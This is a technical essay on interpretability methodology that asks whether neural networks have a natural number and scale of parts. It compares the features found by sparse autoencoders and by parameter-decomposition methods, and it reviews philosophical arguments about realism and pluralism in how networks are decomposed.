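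Changing the sparsity also affected persistence. At 4,096 latents, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered persistence from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Most of the larger dictionaries in that comparison still used 64 active latents, so the mismatch may account for some of the drop. The cleanest comparison starts from 32,768 latents, where the source and both larger dictionaries can all use 128 active latents. Persistence there was 39.3% for Gemini and 41.5% for Nemotron, so a substantial share of features persisted even with sparsity held constant.

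### What a match can miss

An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so "pet + cat" counts as a match for "pet" at a threshold of 0.7. The family latent in the example has a cosine of 0.87 with "pet + cat" and 0.82 with "pet". It would therefore count as persistent across all three sizes, although no latent in the middle dictionary is active on all pets. Comparing activity wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the correlation between the family latent and "pet + cat" is also just above 0.7 if fewer than about 4% of texts involve pets.

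The same thing probably happens with the letter "a". The latent at dictionary size 2,048 pointed in nearly the same direction as the later "a" latent, even though it was active on only 24% of "ab" words. Peng and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, but the family latent would pass the direction test even at 0.8. Using a higher threshold and checking that the latents are active on the same inputs would separate atoms from molecules better.

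Matches also don't show that a latent has any causal role in the network. An embedding model's vector is its final output, so no later layer uses the features in it. Ablating the "potatoes" feature could show how it affects search results, but not whether the network computes anything with it. The atoms in these experiments are therefore parts of a representation, and we would need more evidence to call them mechanisms. Peng and colleagues propose testing the theory next on activations inside language models.

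### Conflicts with earlier results

The atomic theory predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete, as Leask and colleagues found. Their evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, such as the "Einstein" latent, is harder for the theory to explain. Sparsity may explain it. Their GPT-2 SAEs kept an average of only 35 to 44 latents active, whatever the dictionary size. If the model's own $K$ is higher, training would push a large dictionary to learn combinations. Retraining the largest SAE with more active latents would test this, since the "Einstein" direction should then no longer include "scientist" and "German".

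There is some evidence against this explanation. If allowing more active latents brought an SAE closer to the true atoms, SAEs trained with different seeds should agree more. But when Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the share of latents that appeared in nearly every run fell from 62% to 50%. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because molecules can also be reproducible, and the extra latents may represent rare atoms that are hard to learn.

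The results on seeds are easier to reconcile. Paulo and Belrose found a 42% overlap on Pythia, compared with 54.5% for a Gemini dictionary of the same size. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart, while Peng and colleagues compared decoder directions alone. Overlap also falls as dictionaries grow, as one would expect if larger ones contain more rare features. However, Paulo and Belrose also found many latents that were unique to one run yet more active than those shared by all nine, which a simple ordering by prevalence doesn't explain.

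An SAE may recover only the most common features, even when its dictionary size and sparsity match the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used synthetic data with 3,200 known features, 20 active on average, and set each SAE's dictionary size and average number of active latents to match. When some features were much more common than others, a TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all from the most common. This supports the recovery principle, but also shows how few features an SAE may recover. Recovery may have been so much worse than in the simulations by Peng and colleagues because this data had 32 features per dimension, while theirs had eight.

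The postulate may hold for only part of a representation. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these features violate the condition that makes atoms unique. If some of a model's features are similarly crowded, the model could have identifiable atoms in some regions of its representation and no preferred set of directions in others.

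*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes a unique set of atoms, but treats ordinary SAE features as too unstable and unreliable to qualify.

### A fixed vocabulary without a single scale

The largest Gemini dictionary has separate latents for food, potatoes and hash browns. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in it by looking for latents that are usually active when a narrower one is. If the theory is right, the food, potato and hash brown latents could all be atoms, as could "base64" and "digits in base64", and there would be no reason to count only the broader or only the narrower latent as the real mechanism.

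Raising the dictionary size $m$ would then add features in order of how common they are in the training texts, whereas raising the resolution parameter $\gamma$ replaces large groups with smaller ones. Because a common narrow feature can come before a rare broad one, no dictionary size would correspond to a level of generality. The network would have a privileged set of parts, and even a privileged number of them, $M$, but no privileged scale.

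Nobody has found that number, and the count of persistent latents shows no sign of levelling off. The Gemini dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents have 303, 2,974 and 15,881 persistent ones, respectively. The recovery principle covers only dictionaries smaller than $M$, and the simulations stop at $M$, so it is unclear what an SAE would do with more than $M$ latents. Some latents in the largest dictionary already look more like memorised text than atomic concepts. One responds to the sentence "Percent Daily Values are based on a 2,000 calorie diet", which appears many times in the training data.

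## Parameter decomposition and the number of parts it finds

The dictionaries in the previous two sections kept gaining latents as researchers allowed more. In parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations, the number of parts levels off. This makes it the most promising way to look for a privileged number of parts, but the number can stay the same even if the parts themselves change with every run.

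### Splitting the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) began this line of work by introducing attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same dimension. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each vector contributes to the output, keeps the few that contribute most, and trains their sum to give the same output as the full network. A penalty favours vectors whose weight matrices have low rank. APD is motivated by the minimum description length principle, under which a good decomposition should describe what the network does on each input with a few simple parts.

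APD takes a lot of compute because every part is as large as the network. The researcher also has to decide in advance how many parts an input should use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains a second network to estimate the *causal importance* of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).

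The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps this design. Each subcomponent $c$ has a causal importance $g_c$ and a mask $m_c$, and the masked pieces add up to a new weight matrix:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top$$

Here $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full, while one with an importance of 0 can stay in full, shrink by any amount or disappear. The network should make nearly the same predictions with $W'$ as with $W$ for every choice of the $r_c$. There are too many choices to check them all, so SPD tries random ones, and VPD also runs an optimiser to search for those that change the predictions most. The part of $W$ that the subcomponents don't account for forms an extra piece, whose importance is always 0.

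Two penalties keep the parts few and simple. One penalizes the sum of the causal importances, so that each input uses few subcomponents. It can't separate two mechanisms that work on different inputs if their sum has rank one, because one subcomponent that matters on 1,000 tokens incurs the same penalty as two that matter on 500 each. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits in eight groups, where the circuits in each group sum to a rank-one matrix. The importance penalty doesn't favor 64 parts over eight.

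VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty of roughly $n_c \log_2(1 + n_c)$ for each subcomponent, where $n_c$ is the number of tokens in a batch on which it matters. The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent that matters on 1,000 tokens, and about 8,970 in total for two that matter on 500 each.

### Why splitting a mechanism raises the loss

Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. Its weight matrix, the 2 × 2 identity, is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one for each axis, and copying most inputs requires both.

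We can instead replace these with four pieces, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, each of which copies the part of the input that lies along its direction. An input that points along one of these directions needs only one piece, so the importance penalty falls. An SAE gains from splitting a latent in the same way. For the input $(1, 0)$, the piece at 0 degrees gives the correct output by itself. But the other three are supposed to be irrelevant, so adding any of them should change nothing. Adding the piece at 45 degrees gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, which is too long and points the wrong way. Adding all three gives $(2, 0)$, which is twice the correct output.

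Shrinking the pieces to half their size makes the four add up to the identity matrix, but a single piece then gives only half the correct output. No scaling gives the correct output both from a single piece and from all four together, so the split that lowers the importance penalty raises the reconstruction loss.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* includes a direct test on a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then passes them through a 2 × 2 identity matrix. A transcoder could lower its loss on this network by adding ever narrower latents. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents for the identity matrix but used only two.

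Another of its toy networks computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD had split the network's output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one for each function. SPD split the same matrix into 50 subcomponents. Many of these were active when the input involved only one function, so the paper treats all 50 as a single part of rank 50 and attributes APD's result to a badly chosen setting. When the importance penalty was too strong, SPD also gave about one subcomponent per function. The post that announced VPD, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, traces this SPD result to an error that let causal importances become negative.

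The same matrix has therefore been counted as one part, 50 or 100. A mistake caused part of the disagreement, but the difference between one and 50 depends on whether one counts rank-one pieces or the mechanism they form. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, met the same ambiguity when they applied SPD to a toy transformer that copies a token from earlier in a sequence. SPD found a single subcomponent in each of five of the model's six matrices. It found 11 in the sixth, probably because that matrix has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens, which doesn't fit in one dimension.

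### The count stays level

To test whether VPD splits mechanisms in a real language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it four times on their 67-million-parameter model. The main run had room for 38,912 subcomponents, and the others had room for half, twice and four times as many. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs ended with 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents and about the same sparsity and reconstruction error. Transcoders on the same model used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same difference in every other model they decomposed, although these were toy models and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

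The layers also differed in how many subcomponents they used. In the main run, each of the four layers had room for 9,728, but the first used 3,709 and the second used 848, so the available capacity didn't determine the number used.

The total depends on the definition of "live". If a subcomponent counts as live when its average causal importance is above one in a million, the main run has 9,972 live subcomponents, over 40% more. Average importance usually drops sharply between live and dead subcomponents, but many subcomponents have tiny, meaningless activations, which makes it hard to choose a cutoff based on how often they are active.

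A more serious limitation is that the test varied only the capacity, not the penalty weights, which are the settings most like a resolution parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the importance penalty's weight as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. If the frequency penalty is too weak, the decomposition tends to have fewer subcomponents, which do several unrelated jobs. The live count would therefore probably change with these weights. A count that also stayed level over a wide range of penalty weights would be much better evidence that the number is a property of the network.

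Bushnaq and colleagues checked for splitting more directly by comparing the output directions of parts in small and large decompositions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the transcoder with 32,000 latents. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match in the largest run.

The 2.7% is less impressive than it looks, because VPD subcomponents had few close matches of any kind across these runs. A subcomponent that disappears from the larger decomposition also lacks two matches there, so it too keeps the figure low. The share with exactly one match would show whether the larger run kept the same parts, and low similarity between the runs suggests that it often didn't.

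### The parts differ between runs

Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the decomposition with five random seeds. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another and averaged these similarities:

| Parts compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD output vectors ($U$) | 0.48 |
| VPD input vectors ($V$) | 0.52 |
| VPD rank-one matrices ($UV^\top$) | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents after grouping | 0.32 |
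| Transcoder latents, trained to preserve the model's output | 0.44 |
| Transcoder latents, trained to reproduce activations | 0.81 |

Untrained subcomponents score only about 0.13 for single vectors and 0.01 for rank-one matrices, so the runs share some structure. But VPD is far less consistent than ordinary transcoders, which fill a dictionary of any size. The score for rank-one matrices is the lowest because the similarity of two such matrices is the product of the similarities of their two vectors. If both vectors were equally similar across runs, each would need a similarity of about 0.84 for the matrices to reach the common matching threshold of 0.7.

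The copying mechanism shows how different runs can find the same number of parts but different parts. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane give two rank-one pieces that add up to the identity matrix. If one run used directions 45 degrees from those of another, the best similarity would be 0.71 for the vectors and 0.5 for the rank-one matrices. Both runs would have found the same mechanism and would report two pieces, but the pieces would differ, because the network would determine only how many there are.

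If this were the main reason for the low scores, grouping the pieces into whole mechanisms should make the runs agree. Grouping them raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. But the grouping may have been poor, since nobody had tuned it carefully, so this result is inconclusive.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) lists other possible reasons. Training may not have finished. The vectors may also have drifted together. If the vectors that one matrix writes and another reads both rotate by the same amount, they still match, and the model's behavior doesn't change. This drift seems most common in the query and key matrices, which determine which positions an attention head attends to.

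Vigouroux and Sharkey got better agreement between seeds by decomposing much less of the model. Their targeted version of VPD explains only a chosen set of inputs and leaves everything else in one large piece per matrix. They applied it to the same 67-million-parameter model, with two prompts as the target, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Runs with two different seeds found closely matching subcomponents, especially in their input vectors. A narrow task may therefore have reproducible parts even when decomposing the whole model doesn't find them reliably.

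Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much agreement to expect between seeds. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms, and they care more about whether the parts are faithful to the computation. On that view, low agreement wouldn't be a failure of the method, but it would mean that the 7,000 parts from any one run are just one way to decompose the network.

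### Removing and rewiring the parts

The subcomponents with a causal importance above zero, about 205 per token, account for much of the model's behaviour but not all of it. Keeping only these raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

Removing some combinations of the "unimportant" subcomponents harms the model. In a search for the worst combination to remove, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8.

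Part of this may be unavoidable. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each push an output up or down by one unit at random. Together they typically shift it by about 100 units, because most pushes cancel out. Removing only the pieces that push down would leave a shift of about 5,000 units. To limit this effect, Bushnaq and colleagues require the search to use the same masks for every text in a batch, so that it finds systematic faults instead of exploiting noise in a single text. They still think much greater robustness is possible, and they don't know how much a faithful decomposition needs.

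The causal evidence is much stronger on narrow tasks. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model using the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as the target, and found 248 subcomponents. In two places in the model, they swapped the output directions of a subcomponent specific to the numpy prompt and one specific to the pandas prompt. The edited model then completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training doesn't optimise for such swaps, so their success is good evidence that these subcomponents store the two associations.

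An outside test on larger models was less favourable to VPD. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four examples on which a subcomponent was active and one from a different subcomponent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. With VPD's subcomponents, the language model was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen3 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing the VPD subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature was no more selective than removing random ones.

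Cao and colleagues tested VPD on isolated matrices and trained it themselves, so the poor results could come from penalty weights that didn't suit these models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents once they ignored very low importances. However, Cao and colleagues tried the same filter and still got scores near chance on the larger models.

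Their explanation is that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone don't determine which one the model uses. They tied each rank-one piece to a feature in the activations, which brought the score to between 57% and 68%. But they fixed the number of pieces in advance, at 36,864 for the two larger models, so this improvement doesn't establish how many parts a matrix has.

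### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

A mechanism can have a rank above one or span several matrices, so the live count is a count of pieces, not of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose a way to group subcomponents by minimum description length. If there are $k$ groups, the cost of a grouping is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left( \log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i \right)$$

where $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ matters and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces in it. A group matters whenever any of its pieces does. Each time, one has to say which of the $k$ groups it is, which takes $\log_2 k$ bits, and describe its contents, which takes a number of bits proportional to $r_i$. The researcher sets $\alpha$, the weight of the second term. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs, mostly choosing those that lower the cost the most.

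Take two single pieces that each matter on $s$ tokens, and let $c$ be the share of those tokens on which the other one matters too. Separately, they cost $2s(\log_2 k + \alpha)$. A merged group matters on $(2 - c)s$ tokens and contains two pieces, so it costs about $(2 - c)s(\log_2 k + 2\alpha)$. Merging therefore changes the cost by

$$s \left[ 2\alpha(1 - c) - c \log_2 k \right]$$

This is negative, so the pieces should merge, if

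$$\alpha < \frac{c}{1 - c} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2} \qquad \text{or, equivalently,} \qquad c > \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \log_2 k}$$

The first form is the condition that Bushnaq and colleagues publish. (Their general formula for merging any two groups reuses the symbol for the number of tokens the groups share. It has to stand for the number of tokens on which the merged group matters, or every merger would lower the cost.)

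With $\alpha = 1$ and 7,000 groups, $\log_2 k$ is about 12.8, and two pieces merge if they coincide more than about 13.5% of the time. With a million groups, the threshold falls to 9.1%. Whether two pieces belong together therefore depends weakly on how many other pieces the network has.

### Merging parts that never occur together

The published condition treats $\log_2(k - 1)$ as equal to $\log_2 k$. But having one group fewer saves about $1.44/k$ bits every time any group in the network is active. If a group is active on $\bar{s}$ tokens on average, the $k$ groups are active $k\bar{s}$ times in total, so the total saving is about $1.44\,\bar{s}$ bits, whatever the value of $k$.

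What follows is my own calculation from the published cost, and it is untested. Suppose two single pieces are equally common and never matter on the same token. Merging them adds one unnecessary piece to the description on each of $2s$ tokens, at a cost of $2\alpha s$. The rest of the network saves $1.44\,\bar{s}$. The total cost therefore falls if

$$s < \frac{0.72}{\alpha}\, \bar{s}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, two unrelated subcomponents merge if each is active less than about 0.72 times as often as the average. In the main run, the average live subcomponent matters on about 2.1% of tokens, so the limit would be about 1.5%. Some subcomponents matter on nearly every token and raise the average, so most of the others could fall below this limit.

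For pieces that sometimes coincide, adding the same saving to the published condition gives

$$c > \frac{2\alpha - 1.44\,\bar{s}/s}{2\alpha + \log_2 k}$$

The correction matters most when $\alpha$ is small. For 7,000 groups:

| $\alpha$ | Coincidence needed, published condition | Coincidence needed with the full cost, for pieces of average frequency | Pieces that never coincide merge below |
|---|---|---|---|
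| 0.1 | 1.5% | none | 7.2 times the average frequency |
| 1 | 13.5% | 3.8% | 0.72 times the average frequency |
| 10 | 61% | 57% | 0.072 times the average frequency |

This resembles the resolution limit of modularity, because a change elsewhere in the network can merge two parts that haven't changed. Suppose a network has 7,000 parts that matter on 1.2% of tokens on average. With $\alpha = 1$, two unrelated parts that each matter on 1% of tokens stay separate, because the limit is about 0.87%. Adding 58 parts that matter on every token raises the average to 2.0% and the limit to 1.45%, so the two parts merge.

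This objective also differs from modularity in two ways. Modularity merges two groups only if at least one link connects them, whereas this objective can merge pieces that have no connection. But making the network larger doesn't raise the frequency limit if the new pieces are as common as the old ones.

The cost is lowest at a particular group size even when the pieces are unrelated. If $n$ pieces are equally common and no two are ever active together, putting them in groups of $g$ gives a cost of $\log_2(n/g) + \alpha g$ each time one is active. The minimum is at a $g$ of about $1.44/\alpha$, whatever $n$ is. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best grouping would put 14 or 15 unrelated pieces in each group. A researcher could check for this effect by applying the grouping method to artificial pieces that are never active together and seeing whether it keeps them separate.

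The grouping doesn't affect the live count, because VPD finds the subcomponents first. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the grouping in their analysis, because most subcomponents were already easy to interpret, and they say they didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. They suggest choosing it by deciding how often two pieces should coincide before they merge. The researcher then sets the scale of the mechanisms, much as with $\gamma$ in community detection. The grouping compares pieces only on the same token, so it can't join parts of a mechanism that work at different places in a text, as the query and key pieces of an induction head may.

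### Backup mechanisms and the choice of inputs

The live count may also be too low. Suppose a network has two mechanisms, A and B, either of which can do the same job alone. VPD can mark A as important and B as unimportant. As long as A stays in place, removing any part of B changes nothing, so the result passes even the strictest ablation test. Leaving B out lowers the importance penalty, and a run with another seed could equally well keep B and leave out A.

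Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this in their targeted decompositions. If a subcomponent has a hidden backup, removing it should do little damage to the full model but more to a model that contains only the important subcomponents. To check the test, they trained a toy model to copy a token while randomly switching off one of its two attention layers, so that each layer learned to do the job alone. The decomposition missed many of the redundant subcomponents.

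They then applied the test to two decompositions of language models. They found preliminary evidence of missed backups in the decomposition for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, but no clear sign of any in the one for numpy and pandas. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, because removing one must do almost no damage to the full model and measurable damage to the stripped-down one, so the problem could be more common than these results suggest. It would matter to someone trying to delete a fact from a model, since removing every part on the list could leave a working copy behind.

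The number of parts also depends on which inputs the decomposition has to explain. On the two import prompts, the full decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model uses 1,708 subcomponents. The targeted decomposition of the same model needs only 77. One reason is that pieces which are always active together, in the same proportions, can merge into a single rank-one piece without any loss. In the extreme case of a single activation vector $x$, one piece is enough to reproduce the output of any matrix $W$:

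$$\frac{(Wx)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\, x = Wx$$

More varied inputs separate the subcomponents. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model separately for each prompt, 69 of the 77 subcomponents had a strong match in at least one of the two results. Of these, 18 matched only for numpy, 19 only for pandas, and 32 for both. The subcomponents were consistent, but only comparing the prompts showed which were specific to one library.

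The full training data can leave mechanisms merged in the same way. In the discussion below *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a VPD developer says the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token or always active together. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise researchers to choose target data that separate the mechanisms of interest "at the desired granularity".

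## Does the right scale belong to the network or to the question asked?

Vigouroux and Sharkey advise researchers to choose inputs that separate mechanisms "at the desired granularity", which may seem to leave granularity up to the researcher. *Realists* think instead that a network has parts of its own, which a good enough method would find. *Pluralists* think that many decompositions can be correct and that the purpose of a study determines which one to use. *Scale-relative realism* is the intermediate view that researchers have to specify a scale first, but the network then determines the parts, and perhaps also which scales are worth specifying.

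### The case for natural parts

Sharkey and colleagues mostly write as realists. They treat the faults of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as reasons to look for better methods, not as signs that there is nothing to find. For example, SAEs trained on general text usually lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have one. Sharkey and colleagues call this dependence on the data undesirable in a method meant to find the fundamental units of computation. A realist can easily explain it by saying that the model had a refusal mechanism all along, but general text rarely activated it.

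SAEs are also inaccurate enough that disagreement between them is weak evidence about the network. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Realists can also point out that many researchers once hoped single neurons would be the basic units, an idea they took from neuroscience. They gave it up after finding polysemantic neurons in both artificial and biological networks. If the choice of units were only a matter of convenience, it's hard to see how experiments could have counted against neurons. But showing that some choices are wrong doesn't show that exactly one is right.

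Realists can blame the methods for only so long before a better one has to return the same parts repeatedly. So far, the parameter decomposition whose number of parts varies least still returns different parts for different seeds. Sharkey and colleagues also concede that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature.

### What scaling laws imply about parts

A more positive argument for realism comes from scaling laws. As language models get larger, their loss falls roughly as a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this by supposing that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or *quanta*, which networks learn in order from most to least used. Suppose that the share of predictions that need quantum $k$ is

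$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

and that a model loses a fixed amount whenever it needs a quantum it hasn't learned. After it has learned the first $n$, its remaining excess loss is

$$\sum_{k > n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a power law. With $\alpha = 1$, learning twice as many quanta halves the excess loss. The hypothesis also explains why some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, since a model either has a quantum or doesn't.

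But the same curve would fit quanta of a different size. If we split every quantum into ten narrower ones, each needed a tenth as often, a model that has learned $10n$ narrow quanta would have the same excess loss as one that has learned $n$ broad ones. The exponent would still be $\alpha$, and only the constant in front would change. We can't use the constant to tell the two cases apart unless we already know how many quanta a model of a given size has learned.

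Sudden learning is better evidence about the size of the parts than a smooth power law is. If ten narrow skills always appeared together during training, there would be good reason to count them as one quantum, and if they appeared separately, as ten. The power law averages over a huge number of skills, so it can't distinguish these cases.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the search for the "One True Decomposition". It draws on work by the philosopher Carl Craver and others on mechanisms in the life sciences. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a circuit, then explain the firing in terms of ion channels. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and neither is more real. Which matters more depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control.

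On this view, feature splitting needn't be a fault, because a latent for base64 and several latents for kinds of base64 could describe the same model at two levels of detail. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they match a unique real structure.

The comparison with biology shows that a system can have several levels of mechanism, but it doesn't show that the levels are a matter of choice. Cells have membranes regardless of what biologists want to explain. The division into cells makes the body nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, which is why the cell is a useful level for so many purposes. Whether a neural network has similar boundaries is an empirical question, and a network without them would fit the picture of nested mechanisms less well.

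Some disagreements about the number of parts also arise simply because people are counting different things. Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its *content*, the property it represents. In the case of feature absorption, a single latent stood for both "is the word *short*" and "starts with S", so one vehicle had two contents. Someone counting vehicles and someone counting contents would get different totals, though they may agree completely about the network.

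### What a purpose can't make true

Even if purpose picks the level, the network still limits which decompositions are correct. Suppose two latents have activities $a$ and $b$, and the model adds $a - b$ to its score for some word. An analyst merges the latents into a coarse part that records only their total activity, $a + b$. Setting this part to 1 has no definite effect on the score. It adds 1 if all the activity is in the first latent, subtracts 1 if it is all in the second, and does nothing if they share it equally. The merged part is therefore a mistake for this word, even if the analyst finds it convenient.

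If the score for another word depends on $a + b$, the same merger works perfectly for that word. So the analyst's purpose matters, because it determines which output to look at. But once they have specified the output and the acceptable error, whether the merger works is a fact about the network.

A pluralist can therefore reject a decomposition on several grounds:

- **It fails on new cases.** Its parts should predict what happens on inputs and interventions that the analyst didn't use to find them.
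- **It does no better than chance.** The neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues built from activation alone explained slightly fewer prompts than shuffled communities did, so their boundaries added nothing.
- **Its interventions are ambiguous.** Different ways of setting a coarse part to the same value should have nearly the same effect on the chosen output.
- **Its levels don't fit together.** If one mechanism is supposed to contain five others, changing the five should have the effect that the account of the larger mechanism predicts.

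These tests allow for many correct decompositions, but they also weaken the contrast Williams and colleagues draw between being useful and matching real structure. A decomposition that reliably supports interventions does so because it captures something about how the network works. Pluralists can still reasonably deny that only one decomposition does this.

### Interpreting at a given precision

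In *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), Dmitry Vaintrob argues that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". He begins with two absurd extremes. A table that predicts the next word from only the previous two or three accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained model and a large Llama model, but nobody would say it explains Llama. At the other extreme, a complete account would have to include every accident of training, such as the order in which the model saw its data.

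Explaining everything that lowers the loss still requires choosing a precision, because a network with spare parameters can use them to memorise individual training examples, each of which lowers the training loss a little. Counting only what helps on new text doesn't remove that choice. If fans have copied a quotation from an obscure story onto a few dozen web pages, it will probably appear in both the training text and the test text. A circuit that memorises the quotation then helps on new text too, though it is much less general than a circuit for Python comments. Vaintrob concludes that circuits lie on a spectrum from memorisation to generalisation, with no sharp line to mark where an explanation should stop.

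He proposes a way to move along this spectrum, called *natural degradation*. Starting from the trained weights, an algorithm alternates steps that reduce the loss with random noise, so the weights move randomly among nearby settings with a chosen, somewhat higher loss. In theory, this destroys circuits that need a lot of information for little benefit and keeps the more efficient ones. A researcher could then repeat an experiment at several levels of degradation to see which findings hold.

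Whether any level stands out depends on what the network contains. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a grammar circuit lowers the loss by $10^{-5}$ for each parameter it uses, and a memorised quotation by $10^{-9}$, and that a circuit disappears when the noise passes a threshold proportional to this benefit. The grammar circuit would then survive up to ten thousand times the noise that removes the quotation. If every circuit resembled one of these two, the range between those thresholds would be a plateau where the same circuits survive, and the network would have a natural scale. If the benefits took every value in between, each increase in noise would remove a few more circuits and no level would stand out.

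The quantization model suggests the second case. With $\alpha = 1$, the 100th quantum is only about 2% more common than the 101st, so if quanta need similar numbers of parameters, there is no gap at which to stop. A network could then have natural parts, as realists think, without a natural scale. The theory of atomic features similarly gave a fixed set of atoms but no privileged level of generality.

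Vaintrob also suggests taking the scale from a comparison with a stronger model. If a much better model has a loss 0.2 lower, one would study the weaker model at a precision of 0.2 and count a behaviour as general if it survives that much degradation. This gives a definite number, but it changes when someone trains a better model, even though the network under study stays the same. It would settle only as the stronger models approached the best possible predictions. Vaintrob says loss may not be a good measure of precision and better ones probably exist.

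### Coarse-graining and relevance

Physicists have a well-developed theory of how descriptions change with scale, called *renormalisation*. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob, 2026) proposes adapting it to neural networks. A renormalisation step starts with *coarse-graining*, which replaces many detailed variables with fewer, broader ones, for example by averaging neighbours. *Rescaling* then adjusts the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one.

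A simple case shows what repeated steps do. Take a large collection of independent random numbers from the same distribution. Add them in pairs and divide each sum by $\sqrt{2}$:

$$x' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This multiplies the mean by $\sqrt{2}$, leaves the variance unchanged and divides the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, by $\sqrt{2}$. After ten steps, each number combines 1,024 of the originals. The mean is 32 times as large as at the start, and the skewness is 1/32 as large.

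In renormalisation terms, the mean is *relevant* because it grows under coarse-graining, the skewness is *irrelevant* because it shrinks, and the variance is *marginal* because it stays the same. Someone who cares only about the large-scale result can therefore ignore the skewness and calculate how little error this causes. Interpretability researchers have no comparable way to calculate the error from dropping weak latents.

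Greenspan and colleagues most want *separation of scales*, which means that once we know the coarse quantities, no change confined to the fine details can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. This is demanding because small details can add up. The parameter decomposition in the previous section doesn't meet this condition for arbitrary combinations of its parts, since removing some sets of "unimportant" subcomponents ruined the model's predictions.

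### Cutoffs in the model and in the tool

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two limits on how fine a description can be. An *implicit cutoff* comes from the trained model, because a network with finite data and parameters can learn the structure of its data only down to some level of detail. An *explicit cutoff* comes from the tool used to analyze the network, such as the size of an SAE's dictionary or the number of clusters.

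The network's implicit cutoff is like the pixels of a digital photograph, and the explicit cutoff is like the zoom setting on a screen. Zooming out hides detail. Zooming in past the pixels adds nothing about the scene, and any extra smoothness comes from the software. A dictionary that is too small misses some of the network's distinctions. The explicit cutoff should still be no finer than the implicit one, because a dictionary that is too large may add distinctions the network doesn't make.

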